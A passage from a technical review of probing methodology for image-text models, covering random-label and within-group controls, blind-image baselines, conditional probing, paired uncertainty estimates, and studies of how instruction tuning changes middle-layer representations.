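| Counting from 1 to 4 | 94.4 / 23.8 | 95.7 / 25.7 | 81.2 / 9.0 |
| Position (left, right, above, below) | 49.8 / 25.4 | 49.8 / 23.6 | 37.6 / 22.5 |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder and connector preserve details such as a dog's breed, but that these details do not reach the response. They take the low control scores as evidence that the probes are valid.

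The response probe's control score of 9.0 on counting is odd, because guessing among four answers gives 25. Accepting that score would make the response probe the most selective of the three on this task (72.2 points, against 70.6 for the visual probe), although its real accuracy is 13 points lower than the visual probe's. A control score so far below chance suggests a problem, perhaps labels that are distributed differently in the training and test sets, and shouldn't count in the probe's favour.

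The paper comes closest to a before-and-after comparison with BLIP-2 and its instruction-tuned counterpart, InstructBLIP. In the response space, counting accuracy rose from 26.0 to 82.0 percent, while dog breed accuracy fell from 58.1 to 28.5 percent. Neither model has control scores, so the paper doesn't show whether the probes behaved the same way on both.

Shuffling labels among images is also a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. Each image gets its own random label and the test images are new, so nothing the probe memorised in training applies to them. Even a very large probe should score near chance, and selectivity is then just accuracy minus chance. This control can detect mistakes such as the same image appearing in both training and test data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of how to detect benchmark questions in a text model's training data, uses random labels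 in this way. If a probe trained on random labels scores above chance, the procedure has a leak.

A closer equivalent of the original would give each kind of object a random label, such as "blue" for every banana and "grey" for every strawberry, and test on new pictures of the same kinds. The probe could then score well by identifying a banana and outputting the label it had memorised for bananas. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva held out whole kinds of objects, which prevents this memorisation without a control task.

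*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) ran a random-label control on five variants of a training stage. Each variant fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 2,500 steps to produce latents, vectors that the model feeds back into itself between reading the image and answering. The variants differed in how they supervised the latents. The probes had to predict the letter of the right answer, from A to D, for the 191 questions in V*Bench, which tests visual search in cluttered scenes. One probe read the last latent, and another read the answer state, the activations from which the model produces its answer.

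For the control, Zhang and colleagues assigned each question one of four letters, chosen uniformly at random. In every variant, selectivity was above 25 points at the answer state and below 10 at the latent. They conclude that a probe can decode the answer after the latent but not from the latent itself.

The right answers are not evenly distributed, however. A is correct 71 times, B 70 times, C 27 times and D 23 times. Zhang and colleagues give chance as 25 percent, but a probe that always predicts A scores 71/191 = 37.2 percent. They don't calculate this baseline, and it changes how some of their results look:

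| Variant | Latent | Answer state | Answer state minus 37.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.5% | 69.1% | 31.9 |
| Noise added in training | 41.9% | 66.0% | 28.8 |
| Supervision removed partway | 33.0% | 64.9% | 27.7 |
| Latents in two steps | 35.6% | 50.2% | 13.0 |
| Latents in three steps | 34.6% | 48.7% | 11.5 |

Four of the five latent probes do worse than always answering A, which strengthens the conclusion that the latents don't carry the answer in linear form. But at the answer state, the last two variants beat a constant guess by only 13.0 and 11.5 points, about half their selectivity. Shuffling the real letters instead of drawing new ones would have kept their imbalance in the control.

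A single random draw is also noisy. For the latent score of 41.9 percent to have a selectivity below 10, its control score must have been above 31.9 percent, which is more than two standard errors above 25 percent with 191 questions. One of ten control scores could easily be that high by chance, and averaging over many draws would show whether this one was.

Zhang and colleagues also report the probes' cross-entropy on held-out questions, which is the average code length per label in the sense of Voita and Titov. For the variant trained with noise, the answer-state probe was right 66.0 percent of the time, but its cross-entropy was 1.307 nats per label (a nat is 1.44 bits). That is worse than the 1.267 nats it would get by using only how often each letter is correct. The probe must have been confidently wrong often enough to outweigh its correct predictions, which isn't surprising when it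 has 2,048 activations per question and about 150 questions to learn from.

### What random labels leave untouched

The probe's task was easier in *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026). They gave nine models 1,000 questions, once with the photograph and once with a black image, and trained linear probes to predict from the last text position which image the model had received. In every model, the probe at the best layer reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99. Images of random noise were just as easy to distinguish from photographs.

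One control tested whether a probe could separate any two groups, even random ones. The activations for the real photographs in three of the models were divided at random into two halves, and the probe had to tell the halves apart. Its accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 across layers, and did not exceed 0.53 at any layer.

The activations differ between photographs and blank images, but the control doesn't show which difference the probe uses. The probe may be detecting the absence of objects, or just the image's brightness or texture. The difference also doesn't show that the model has any information about the answer. Some of these models invented an answer to nearly every question about a black image (99.4 percent for one model), and others almost never did (1.1 percent for one), yet the probes succeeded on all of them. Hong and Quan claim only that the models register that the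 image is missing, which is a narrower claim than in earlier versions of their paper.

The random-label control also couldn't have revealed a probable flaw in how the main experiment split its data. At the first layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe scored 0.19, which is below the chance level of 0.5, although Hong and Quan call it chance. This model brings in the image through cross-attention, so at the first layer a question's activations are probably the same with the photograph as with the black image. If one version of the question is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe learns one label for those activations and is then tested on the opposite label. Putting both versions on the same side of the split should bring the score back to 0.5. The random-label control used only the photographs, so it had no such pairs.

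Random labels break every connection between the input and the label, including shortcuts. A shortcut therefore raises the real score but not the control score, which increases selectivity. Because a probe can get high selectivity this way, Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

*Cosine Misleads* includes a baseline in which the probe reads the average activations of the question's words instead of the answer state. This probe still scored between 43.9 and 62.2 percent, and in one variant it came within 2.7 points of the answer-state probe. Zhang and colleagues treat this score as a measure of how much the probe can get from the question's text alone. The score may overstate this, because if the image comes before the question in the prompt, the question's activations can already contain visual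 information.

### Controls that keep the shortcut

For a stronger control, the researcher groups the items by a suspected shortcut feature and shuffles the real labels within each group. This keeps the relationship between that feature and the labels but breaks any other relationship between the items and their labels.

Suppose a colour dataset has 100 bananas, of which 80 are yellow and 20 green, and 100 limes, of which 80 are green and 20 yellow. A probe can tell bananas from limes 75 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 100 percent of the time afterwards. At both checkpoints it predicts the usual colour of whichever fruit it identifies, and detects nothing about the actual colour. Its colour accuracy is still 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent before fine-tuning and 80 percent afterwards.

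| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 65% | 80% | +15 |
| Labels shuffled across all fruit | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Labels shuffled within each fruit | 65% | 80% | +15 |
| Selectivity, shuffled across all fruit | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| Selectivity, shuffled within each fruit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an ordinary shuffle of the colour labels, selectivity doubles after fine-tuning, and the model seems to have learned about colour. Shuffling the labels only within each fruit keeps most bananas labelled yellow. The control score then rises as much as the real score, and the apparent gain in selectivity disappears.

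Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this kind of control on text models. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A probe predicted from the activations whether the insertion would produce the right answer. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning did so more often than those from later positions, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone.

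They therefore ran two controls. One gave each position a fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probe had an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the random-label control and 0.552 for the shuffled-label control. The random-label control measures how well a probe can read position when position alone determines the label. The shuffled-label control measures how much position helps on the real task, which is only a little. Subtracting the shuffled-label score from the real probe's score leaves a selectivity of 0.284 that position can't explain.

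Within-group shuffling works only for features the researcher has thought of, and each group needs enough items with different labels. If all the bananas are yellow, shuffling their color labels changes nothing. A continuous feature such as brightness has to be divided into ranges first.

When many features are suspect, Braun trains a classifier on all of them and measures how much better the probe does, a difference he calls "excess separability". His features for text include length, punctuation, short strings of characters, the average of the word embeddings, and how probable the text is according to an unrelated model. For image-text data, a researcher could use the words of the caption, the names of the objects, and the colours and brightness of the picture.

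He then shows that the simple difference can fail badly. In simulations with nothing to detect, a test based on the best layer's excess should have raised a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, but the rate was 3 percent with 96 surface features, 53 percent with 400 and 99 percent with 1,200. Adding features without adding examples lowered the surface classifier's score from 0.652 to 0.570, which made the probe look better by comparison. Beating a weak surface classifier therefore proves little, and the "best" classifier has to be the best one the researcher can find after trying several sizes and settings.

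There is a further limit in a stage comparison. If the classifier uses only the raw inputs, it has the same score S at both checkpoints, and

(after − S) − (before − S) = after − before

so subtracting it makes no difference to the change in score. It shows only whether each probe beats the surface features. To find out whether the activations contribute something more after a stage, a researcher can give the probe the surface features along with the activations, which is called conditional probing and is a matter for the next section.

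Braun's final test compares layers with one another, which cancels S in the same way. It needs a second baseline, estimated from data, for how surface differences affect each layer. On real models the test produced one significant result, with p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 when he included the uncertainty in that baseline. Researchers often treat a baseline as an exact number, which can make a result look more significant than it is.

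### The best of many layers and patches

A probe can also score high because the researcher tried it in many places and reported the best result, as Yoshida and colleagues did with image patches.

They don't calculate how high luck alone could take that score, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose there are 200 patches, each tested on 200 items with two equally common answers, and none of them contains any information. The accuracy at one patch then has a standard error of √(½ × ½ / 200), or 3.54 percentage points. If the patches are independent, the best of 200 will on average be about 2.75 standard errors above 50 percent:

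50 + 2.75 × 3.54 ≈ 60 percent

Neighbouring patches have similar activations, so real patches aren't independent. If 200 patches behave like 20 independent ones, the expected best score is still about 57 percent. With 2,000 test items per patch, the expected best score falls to about 53 percent, even if all 200 patches are independent.

In a before-and-after comparison, this kind of luck can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose no patch has any information before a training stage, so every probe's true accuracy is 50 percent, and afterwards the probe on one patch has a true accuracy of 65 percent. If the best score before the stage is about 60 percent by luck, a real gain of 15 points looks like a gain of about five. Luck can also produce an apparent improvement if the researcher searches more layers or positions at the later checkpoint.

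The simplest remedy is to use one part of the data to choose the layer and patch, and another to report the score. Reporting scores for every layer also works when there are few layers. Mehrafarin and Konstas report results for all three layers they probed in each model. The layers in their main results are within 0.003 AUC of the best, so their choice of layer hardly affects the scores.

A permutation test can account for the search directly. The researcher shuffles the labels, trains the probes again at every layer and position, and records the best score. After repeating this B times, the p-value is

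p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real best score) / (1 + B)

Each shuffle includes the same search as the real analysis, so the p-value accounts for that search. If the data contain many patches from each picture, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole pictures, so that patches from one picture still share a label. Braun points out that retraining thousands of probes need not take much computation. With ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, the predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The researcher computes this matrix once for each layer and training split, and each further shuffle then takes one multiplication by it.

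## Calculating what the stage added

Each checkpoint now has two probe scores. One is its accuracy with the image, A, and the other is its blind baseline, B, on the same items. The four scores give two measures of what the stage did:

raw change = A_after − A_before

corrected change = (A_after − B_after) − (A_before − B_before)

Each of the four scores needs its own probe, trained and tested under the same condition. A probe trained with images might do badly on blind activations just because they are unfamiliar, which would make the baseline too low. A blind test without training also misses patterns that a probe could learn from the dataset, as Brown and colleagues showed with whole models.

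### Why each checkpoint needs its own baseline

Fine-tuning can strengthen a language prior. For the video model that Brown and colleagues fine-tuned, the corrected change is only +1.6 points, because the blind baseline rose almost as much as the score with video. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes strengthening the prior deliberately, by instruction-tuning models with the images withheld before the usual tuning with images. The paper attributes the resulting gains on vision benchmarks mostly to better use of shortcuts in the language.

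The baseline can also fall. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, tests language models and the multimodal models built on them, both without images. The average over six benchmarks rose from 32.7 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.5 but fell from 41.4 to 38.2 for GeminiPro. The largest rises partly reflect answer format. Monkey-Chat scored 39.5 without images, compared with 25.3 for its language model Qwen-7B, but Qwen-7B reached 35.4 when its prompt included two worked examples. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's written answers.

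The same paper defines multi-modal gain as the score with images minus the score without them, so the corrected change is the change in multi-modal gain. It also defines multi-modal leakage as the multimodal model's score without images minus the language model's score, with negative values set to zero. Goyal (2026) objects in *The Expense of Seeing* that setting negative values to zero hides any damage multimodal training does to the language model. For example, GeminiPro's average loss of 3.2 points would count as zero leakage.

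*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports all four scores for a reinforcement learning stage. The scores are the accuracy of the models' own answers on four mathematics benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same as for probes. One version of the stage used ordinary geometry problems, and another replaced every training image with a blank one.

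| Qwen2.5-VL model | With image | Blank image | Raw change | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 39.72 | 23.82 | | |
| 3B, ordinary training | 44.74 | 26.12 | +5.02 | +2.72 |
| 3B, trained on blank images | 42.25 | 25.45 | +2.53 | +0.90 |
| 7B, before | 50.89 | 29.20 | | |
| 7B, ordinary training | 53.52 | 30.68 | +2.63 | +1.15 |
| 7B, trained on blank images | 53.15 | 31.54 | +2.26 | −0.08 |

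Training on blank images can't teach a model anything from pictures, yet it produced half of the raw gain in the 3B model and most of it in the 7B model. Correcting for this removes nearly all of the raw gain in the 7B model but leaves 0.90 points in the 3B model. That remainder could be chance, or the model may have become better at reasoning about what it already extracted from images. A positive corrected change therefore doesn't prove that the stage improved perception.

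Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models rely more on textual priors. Their averages don't clearly support this, since the gap between results on real and blank images widened in both models after ordinary training. But they report no standard errors for these averages, and the corrected change in the 3B model ranges from +0.39 to +6.30 across benchmarks.

### A worked example

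The following numbers are invented. A probe must predict whether a fruit in a photograph is yellow or green, and the text names the fruit. Half the items are bananas, 80 percent of them yellow, and half are limes, 80 percent of them green. Each condition has 2,000 test items.

| | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 78% | 86% | +8 |
| Without the image | 70% | 80% | +10 |
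| Difference | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The blind baseline could rise like this if fine-tuning made the fruit's name easier to decode, as in the earlier example of bananas and limes. The probe would then identify the fruit from the text every time instead of 83 percent of the time.

The raw change of +8 supports the claim that colour became easier to decode from this dataset, but not that the model extracts more colour from the picture, because the text alone could account for the whole gain. The corrected change of −2 means that adding the image now raises accuracy by 6 points instead of 8, but the image removes a slightly larger share of the errors the probe makes without it. Before fine-tuning, the probe was wrong on 30 percent of items without the image, and adding the image removed 8 of those 30 points, or 27 percent. After fine-tuning, it removed 6 of 20 points, or 30 percent.

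The corrected change is also too uncertain to establish a decline. If the four scores are independent, its standard error is

√[(0.78 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 2,000] = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from about −5.6 to +1.6. The rise in the share of errors removed is no more certain, at 3.3 points with a standard error of about 6.4. Neither measure establishes a change in what the image contributes.

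Suppose the researcher builds a balanced control dataset in which half the bananas and half the limes are yellow. The probe scores 58 percent on the pre-trained model and 59 percent on the fine-tuned one, while guessing would score 50. Both checkpoints carry some information about the actual colour, since 58 percent is about seven standard errors above chance. The one-point rise has a standard error of 1.6, so there is no detectable improvement. These results suggest that most of the raw gain came from the text, although the stage may have had an effect on colour perception that was too small for this test to detect.

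### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting the blind baseline assumes that evidence from text and image is additive. *GeoPID* (2026) uses partial information decomposition to distinguish three cases. Information is redundant if both text and image provide it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it appears only when the two are combined. For a yellow banana, the word and the pixels are redundant. If fine-tuning makes the word easier to decode, the overlap grows, and the subtraction attributes more of it to the text even if the visual information is unchanged.

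Suppose the image settles a share g of the items whatever the text says, and the probe relies on the text for the rest. Its accuracy is then

A = g + (1 − g)B, so g = (A − B) / (1 − B)

This g is the share of the blind baseline's errors that the image removes. If g had stayed at 26.7 percent while the baseline rose from 70 to 80, the accuracy with the image would have been 85.3 percent, and the corrected change would have been −2.7. Subtraction would then show a decline even though the image settled exactly as many items as before. Subtraction would be the right measure if the image helped only on items that the text gets wrong, and always on the same number of them.

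The result depends on the scale used. The image multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.52 before fine-tuning and 1.54 after, which is practically no change. The same problem arises in difference-in-differences, a method economists use to compare how two groups change over time. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, notes that if this assumption holds for an outcome in its original units, it generally doesn't hold for the outcome's logarithm. For probes, the corresponding assumption is that the scores with and without the image would have risen by the same number of points if the stage had taught the model nothing visual.

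A balanced dataset largely avoids the dispute. If the blind baseline is 50 percent at both checkpoints, the corrected change equals the raw change, and its sign is the same on all three scales.

Scores near 100 percent cause a related problem. If the fine-tuned baseline were 95 percent, the image could add at most 5 points. With a pre-trained margin of 8, the corrected change would be at most −3, even if the fine-tuned model perceived every colour perfectly. Harder items leave more room for change. Cross-entropy, the average code length used in the previous section, can also improve when accuracy can't, because it falls as the probe gives the right answer a higher probability.

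### A missing image is an unfamiliar input

Text alone is the normal input for a language model that has never received images, but it may not be after multimodal training. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 and its language model, Vicuna, the same multiple-choice exam questions without images. LLaVA got 39.8 percent right and Vicuna got 53.9 percent. LLaVA was also much more overconfident.

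In another experiment, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 88.3 to 72.3 percent when it was given written descriptions instead of the photographs. Accuracy rose back to 84.4 percent when it was shown new pictures generated from those descriptions. A generated picture can't contain more information about the original photograph than its description does, so much of the drop probably came from the absence of an image. But on the exam questions, adding generated pictures raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the gap between LLaVA and Vicuna on those questions more likely reflects changes in the language model itself.

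If the missing image lowers the fine-tuned baseline more than the pre-trained one, the corrected change is too high. In the invented example, a fine-tuned baseline of 76 percent instead of 80 would change the result from −2 to +2. A probe trained on the blind activations can adapt to some of the disruption, but it can't recover information that the model didn't compute.

Researchers use various substitutes for the image. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) takes a majority vote over a black image, a white image, random noise and no image. "No image" means running the language model alone for models such as InstructBLIP, whose training left the language model unchanged, and passing in a null image for models such as LLaVA, whose training changed it. Hong and Quan repeated their analysis with noise instead of black images to check that the choice didn't matter,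 and also tried unrelated photographs. For a comparison of stages, calculating the corrected change separately for each substitute is more informative than taking a vote, because differences between the results show how much they depend on the choice of substitute.

Goyal rejects the whole approach, arguing that removing an image doesn't measure how well a model extracts information from an image that is present. He proposes replacing the image with text that states everything relevant to the task, then measuring how much worse the model does with the real image. This would be of little use for a colour probe, since the text would have to state the colour and the probe could decode it from the text. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that a description isn't a neutral substitute for an image. But Goyal is right that the subtraction measures how much the image adds to the text, not how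 much visual information the model has.

### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes an alternative that doesn't penalise a representation for lacking what the baseline already provides. In the paper's example, a representation records a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one. A probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the word alone, because most words have their usual part of speech. Subtracting the word-only score would therefore give a negative result, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

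Their method trains two probes. One receives the baseline features B, with zeros in place of the activations. The other receives B joined to the activations φ. Their measure of uncertainty is

H(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(y | r) that any probe of the chosen kind can reach

where Y is the label and R is whatever the probe receives. The usable information that the activations add to the baseline is then

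I(φ → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ)

In practice, this is the first probe's cross-entropy on test items minus the second probe's.

To compare stages, the researcher can use the same B at both checkpoints, such as a separate text model's activations for the caption. The change in usable information is

H(Y | B, φ_before) − H(Y | B, φ_after)

As the previous section showed, subtracting the same baseline score from both checkpoints does not affect the change between them. Here H(Y | B) also cancels, but the baseline still affects the result because both remaining probes receive B. If B already names the fruit, a stage that makes the name easier to decode from the activations adds nothing by this measure.

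Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to the ELMo layers from Hewitt and Liang's study. With subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech beyond the word embeddings, and the second layer 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's lead. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the only part-of-speech information that faded in the deeper layers was what the word embeddings already provided.

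If B leaves out some of the information in the text, such as word order, the activations can supply it, and the gain will seem to come from the image. One precaution is to include the blind activations of both checkpoints in B, which covers the text information that either checkpoint extracts without an image. But this makes the probe's input much larger and harder to learn from.

Even without that addition, fitting the larger probe can cause errors. In theory, conditional information is never negative and never smaller than the result of subtraction, because a probe can ignore inputs it doesn't need. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits with conditional probing and 0.18 with subtraction. This tiny discrepancy must come from imperfect estimates, and such errors could be much larger with a few hundred probing examples.

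The kind of probe also matters. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out that a linear model on joined text and image features can only add a score from the text to a score from the image. On an artificial task they built, in which the label depended on how the two inputs combined, a linear model got 52.8 percent right, close to guessing, while two nonlinear models got at least 99 percent. So a linear probe will miss synergistic information if B comes from the text and φ from an image encoder, but if φ comes from a later layer that has already combined text and image, the probe can read the result.

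For a nonlinear probe, Hessel and Lee's method, EMAP, shows how much of the accuracy depends on such combinations. It replaces the score f(tᵢ, vᵢ) for text i and image i with

average of f(tᵢ, vⱼ) over all images j + average of f(tⱼ, vᵢ) over all texts j − average over all pairs

This method keeps what each input contributes separately and removes the rest. On VQAv2, a dataset balanced to require both inputs, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent. The method needs a score for every possible pairing of the two inputs, so 500 items take 250,000 evaluations.

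### The uncertainty of a difference of differences

The standard error of 1.8 points in the worked example treats the four scores as independent, but they normally come from the same test items. An item that is easy at one checkpoint tends to be easy at the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each item when two models answer the same questions. For the corrected change, each item i gets

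dᵢ = (aᵢ,after − bᵢ,after) − (aᵢ,before − bᵢ,before)

where a and b are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with and without the image. The standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of items. If every pair of scores in the example has a correlation of 0.5 across items, the standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.3 points. The interval is then about −4.5 to +0.5, which still includes zero.

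Items that share an image increase the standard error. In one reading test that Miller analysed, 9,622 questions came from only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. If the 2,000 items in the example were four questions about each of 500 photographs, and the four always had the same outcome, the standard error would double.

The interval should also cover the variation between training runs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, that covers both items and random seeds. Adapted to the corrected change, it works as follows:

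1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, and keep all the items that belong to each.
2. Draw as many training seeds as there are runs, also with replacement.
3. Calculate all four scores from the same drawn images and seeds, then the corrected change.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

Using the same draws for all four scores keeps them paired. When each pre-trained checkpoint has several fine-tuning runs, Sellam and colleagues average over those runs within each draw.

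They tested the method on 25 BERT models pre-trained with different seeds. Continued training on text with swapped pronouns lowered a measure of gender bias from 0.423 to 0.261 on average (p = 0.001). Scores before and after overlapped considerably across seeds, but pairing each model with its own continuation made the effect clear. They also compared continued training with full pre-training on the swapped text, using unpaired seeds. Resampling both seeds and items gave p = 0.132, and resampling only the items gave p = 0.053. Resampling only the seeds, which treats the test items as fixed, gave p = 0.005 and would have led a researcher to report a significant difference.

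Some papers average over seeds without resampling them. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) averages over its seeds and resamples only the test items, 1,000 times, so its intervals don't account for how much a new run might differ.

With three seeds, a bootstrap can draw only ten distinct resamples. A t-interval over the runs is safer, but wide. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) uses a critical value of 4.303 for three paired runs and 2.571 for six. If the corrected change has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the interval is ±2.5 points with three runs and ±1.0 with six. Most published multimodal models have only one pre-trained checkpoint, so researchers can usually repeat only the fine-tuning.

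A wide interval around zero doesn't show that a stage had no effect. To test for a negligible effect, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets equivalence bounds in advance, which are the largest changes that would still count as negligible. If the researcher in the example had chosen bounds of ±3 points, the balanced dataset would not support "no change", because its interval extends to +4.1. With the same scores, the researcher would need about 4,700 items per condition to bring the upper end down to +3.

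### The minimum table

A report needs to give enough numbers for readers to recalculate the change on any scale. The table below uses the invented example and adds a row for the control task with random labels. Its intervals treat the scores as independent, but a real report should use paired intervals. The report should also state the number of items, images and seeds, the layer and token position, and what replaced the missing image. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, works from a table of individual items instead of two totals. Publishing such a table, with each item's four outcomes, lets others check the pairing and group the items by image.

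| Measure | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | 78% | 86% | +8 | +5.6 to +10.4 |
| Blind baseline | 70% | 80% | +10 | +7.3 to +12.7 |
| Image minus blind baseline | 8 | 6 | −2 | −5.6 to +1.6 |
| Share of blind errors removed | 27% | 30% | +3 | −9 to +16 |
| Balanced control dataset, with image | 58% | 59% | +1 | −2.1 to +4.1 |
| Balanced control dataset, blind | 50% | 50% | 0 | −3.1 to +3.1 |
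| Random labels, with image | 51% | 52% | +1 | −2.1 to +4.1 |

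## What comparisons of current models have found

Four recent studies compare current image-text models before and after a training stage: instruction tuning, fine-tuning on diagrams, preference training and reinforcement learning. Two of them find that the vision encoder hardly changes, and a third finds that it does change. None compares its probe scores with a random-label control. Only one reports numerical probe scores from both before and after its training stage.

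### Instruction tuning

Palacios and colleagues probed only instruction-tuned models. They used a different measure to compare models before and after tuning.

The probes were logistic regressions, a standard linear classifier, trained on the model's activations at the last position of the prompt. They predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, probe accuracy levelled off around layer 14, at about the accuracy of the model's own answers. In OneVision-1.5-4B, which has 36 layers, it levelled off around layer 20. So a linear probe can predict the answer from activations around the middle of both tuned models, but these results can't show whether tuning made this possible.

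A second test on the tuned models did not use a trained probe. The researchers showed each model pictures from ten classes with ten lettered options, and counted how many of each picture's 30 nearest neighbours in the activations belonged to the same class. The letters changed from prompt to prompt, so "A" could mean a dog in one and a cat in the next. Without this control, pictures of the same class might have been neighbours only because they shared a letter. In LLaVA, the share of same-class neighbours peaked at 0.9 in layer 12, then fell below 0.4 in later layers as the activations regrouped by the letter of the right answer.

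The before-and-after measure is called information imbalance. It shows how well the neighbours in one set of activations predict the neighbours in another. Palacios and colleagues ran each question twice, once with its picture and once with a caption in place of the picture, and took the activations at the last position both times. For question i, they found the nearest neighbour among the picture versions, then looked up how near that same question was among the caption versions. If it was also the nearest there, its rank is 1, and if it was the fortieth nearest, its rank is 40. The imbalance from image to text is

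Δ(image → text) = (2 / N²) × Σ rᵢ, summed over all N questions

where rᵢ is the rank for question i. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. If they have the same neighbours, Δ is close to 0. With 3,000 questions, an average rank of 300 gives 2 × 300 / 3,000 = 0.2.

The result can depend on whether the comparison starts from the captions or the pictures. If the caption activations separate cases that the picture activations do not, caption neighbours will also be close among the pictures, but picture neighbours may be far apart among the captions. In OneVision, the caption activations remained more informative than the picture activations after tuning, especially in the later layers.

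Fine-tuning lowered the imbalance by at least 85 percent in layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B and layers 9 to 25 of OneVision-4B. Two other similarity measures showed a similar trend. The "before" checkpoint of OneVision-4B had already been trained on 85 million image-text pairs.

However, the picture version and the caption version of a prompt contain the same question. Two questions about the colour of a car may be neighbours in both versions, whatever the pictures show. The right answers are also the same, and a model trained to answer questions is likely to encode the answer at the last position. The 85 percent drop may partly reflect these shared questions and answers. A useful control would pair each question with the caption of a different picture to measure how much of the similarity comes from the question.

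Another calculation in the same paper largely avoids the problem. For LLaVA-7B, it compares the average activation over the last 173 of the 576 image positions with the average over the words of the caption. As long as the image and caption come before the question, as they usually do in LLaVA's prompts, neither average can contain anything from the question. These are the results against caption activations from layers 6 to 17, averaged over both directions:

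| Image activations from | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–5 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.6% |
| Layers 6–17 | 0.47 | 0.33 | −30.3% |
| Layers 18–32 | 0.17 | 0.19 | +11.2% |

The drop is still largest in the middle layers, but it is 30 percent rather than 85. The late layers had the lowest imbalance even before tuning, and tuning raised it slightly. An imbalance of 0.33 means that an item's nearest neighbour in one set ranks, on average, about 500th out of 3,000 in the other, so the match is still loose. The drop in the first five layers may come from the connector, which LLaVA's instruction tuning also trains.

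### Tuning only some of the layers

If instruction tuning does most of its work in the middle layers, training those layers alone should be nearly enough. Palacios and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning of LLaVA-7B twice, once training only layers 6 to 16 of the language model and once training only the other 21 layers. They did the same with OneVision-4B, using a public dataset of 780,000 examples for every run, including the fully tuned reference. Both models' connectors, and OneVision's encoder, trained as usual. The scores are percentages of what the fully tuned model reached:

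| Tasks | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching images and captions | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |

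Training the 11 middle layers of LLaVA worked better than training the 21 others, so the number of trained layers doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained blocks of eight consecutive layers at different depths, blocks in the early-to-middle part of the network did best. The advantage of the middle layers tended to be larger on benchmarks where models lose more of their score without the image (a rank correlation of about 0.5).

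Part of LLaVA's gap probably has little to do with images. On CommonsenseQA, a text-only test of everyday knowledge, the fully tuned model got 60.5 percent right and the model with only its middle layers trained got 61.4, but the model with only its outer layers trained got 41.9. Training the outer layers alone seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer text questions, which could easily lower its scores on image questions too. OneVision showed no such damage, and its gap between the two runs was 2.4 points, compared with 5.2 for LLaVA.

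The percentages also lack a baseline. Without a run that trains the connector and leaves the whole language model frozen, we don't know how much of the 93.7 percent depends on training any language-model layers. The experiment shows that changing the middle layers is enough to reach nearly full performance, but not that ordinary instruction tuning makes its important changes there.

### Fine-tuning on diagrams

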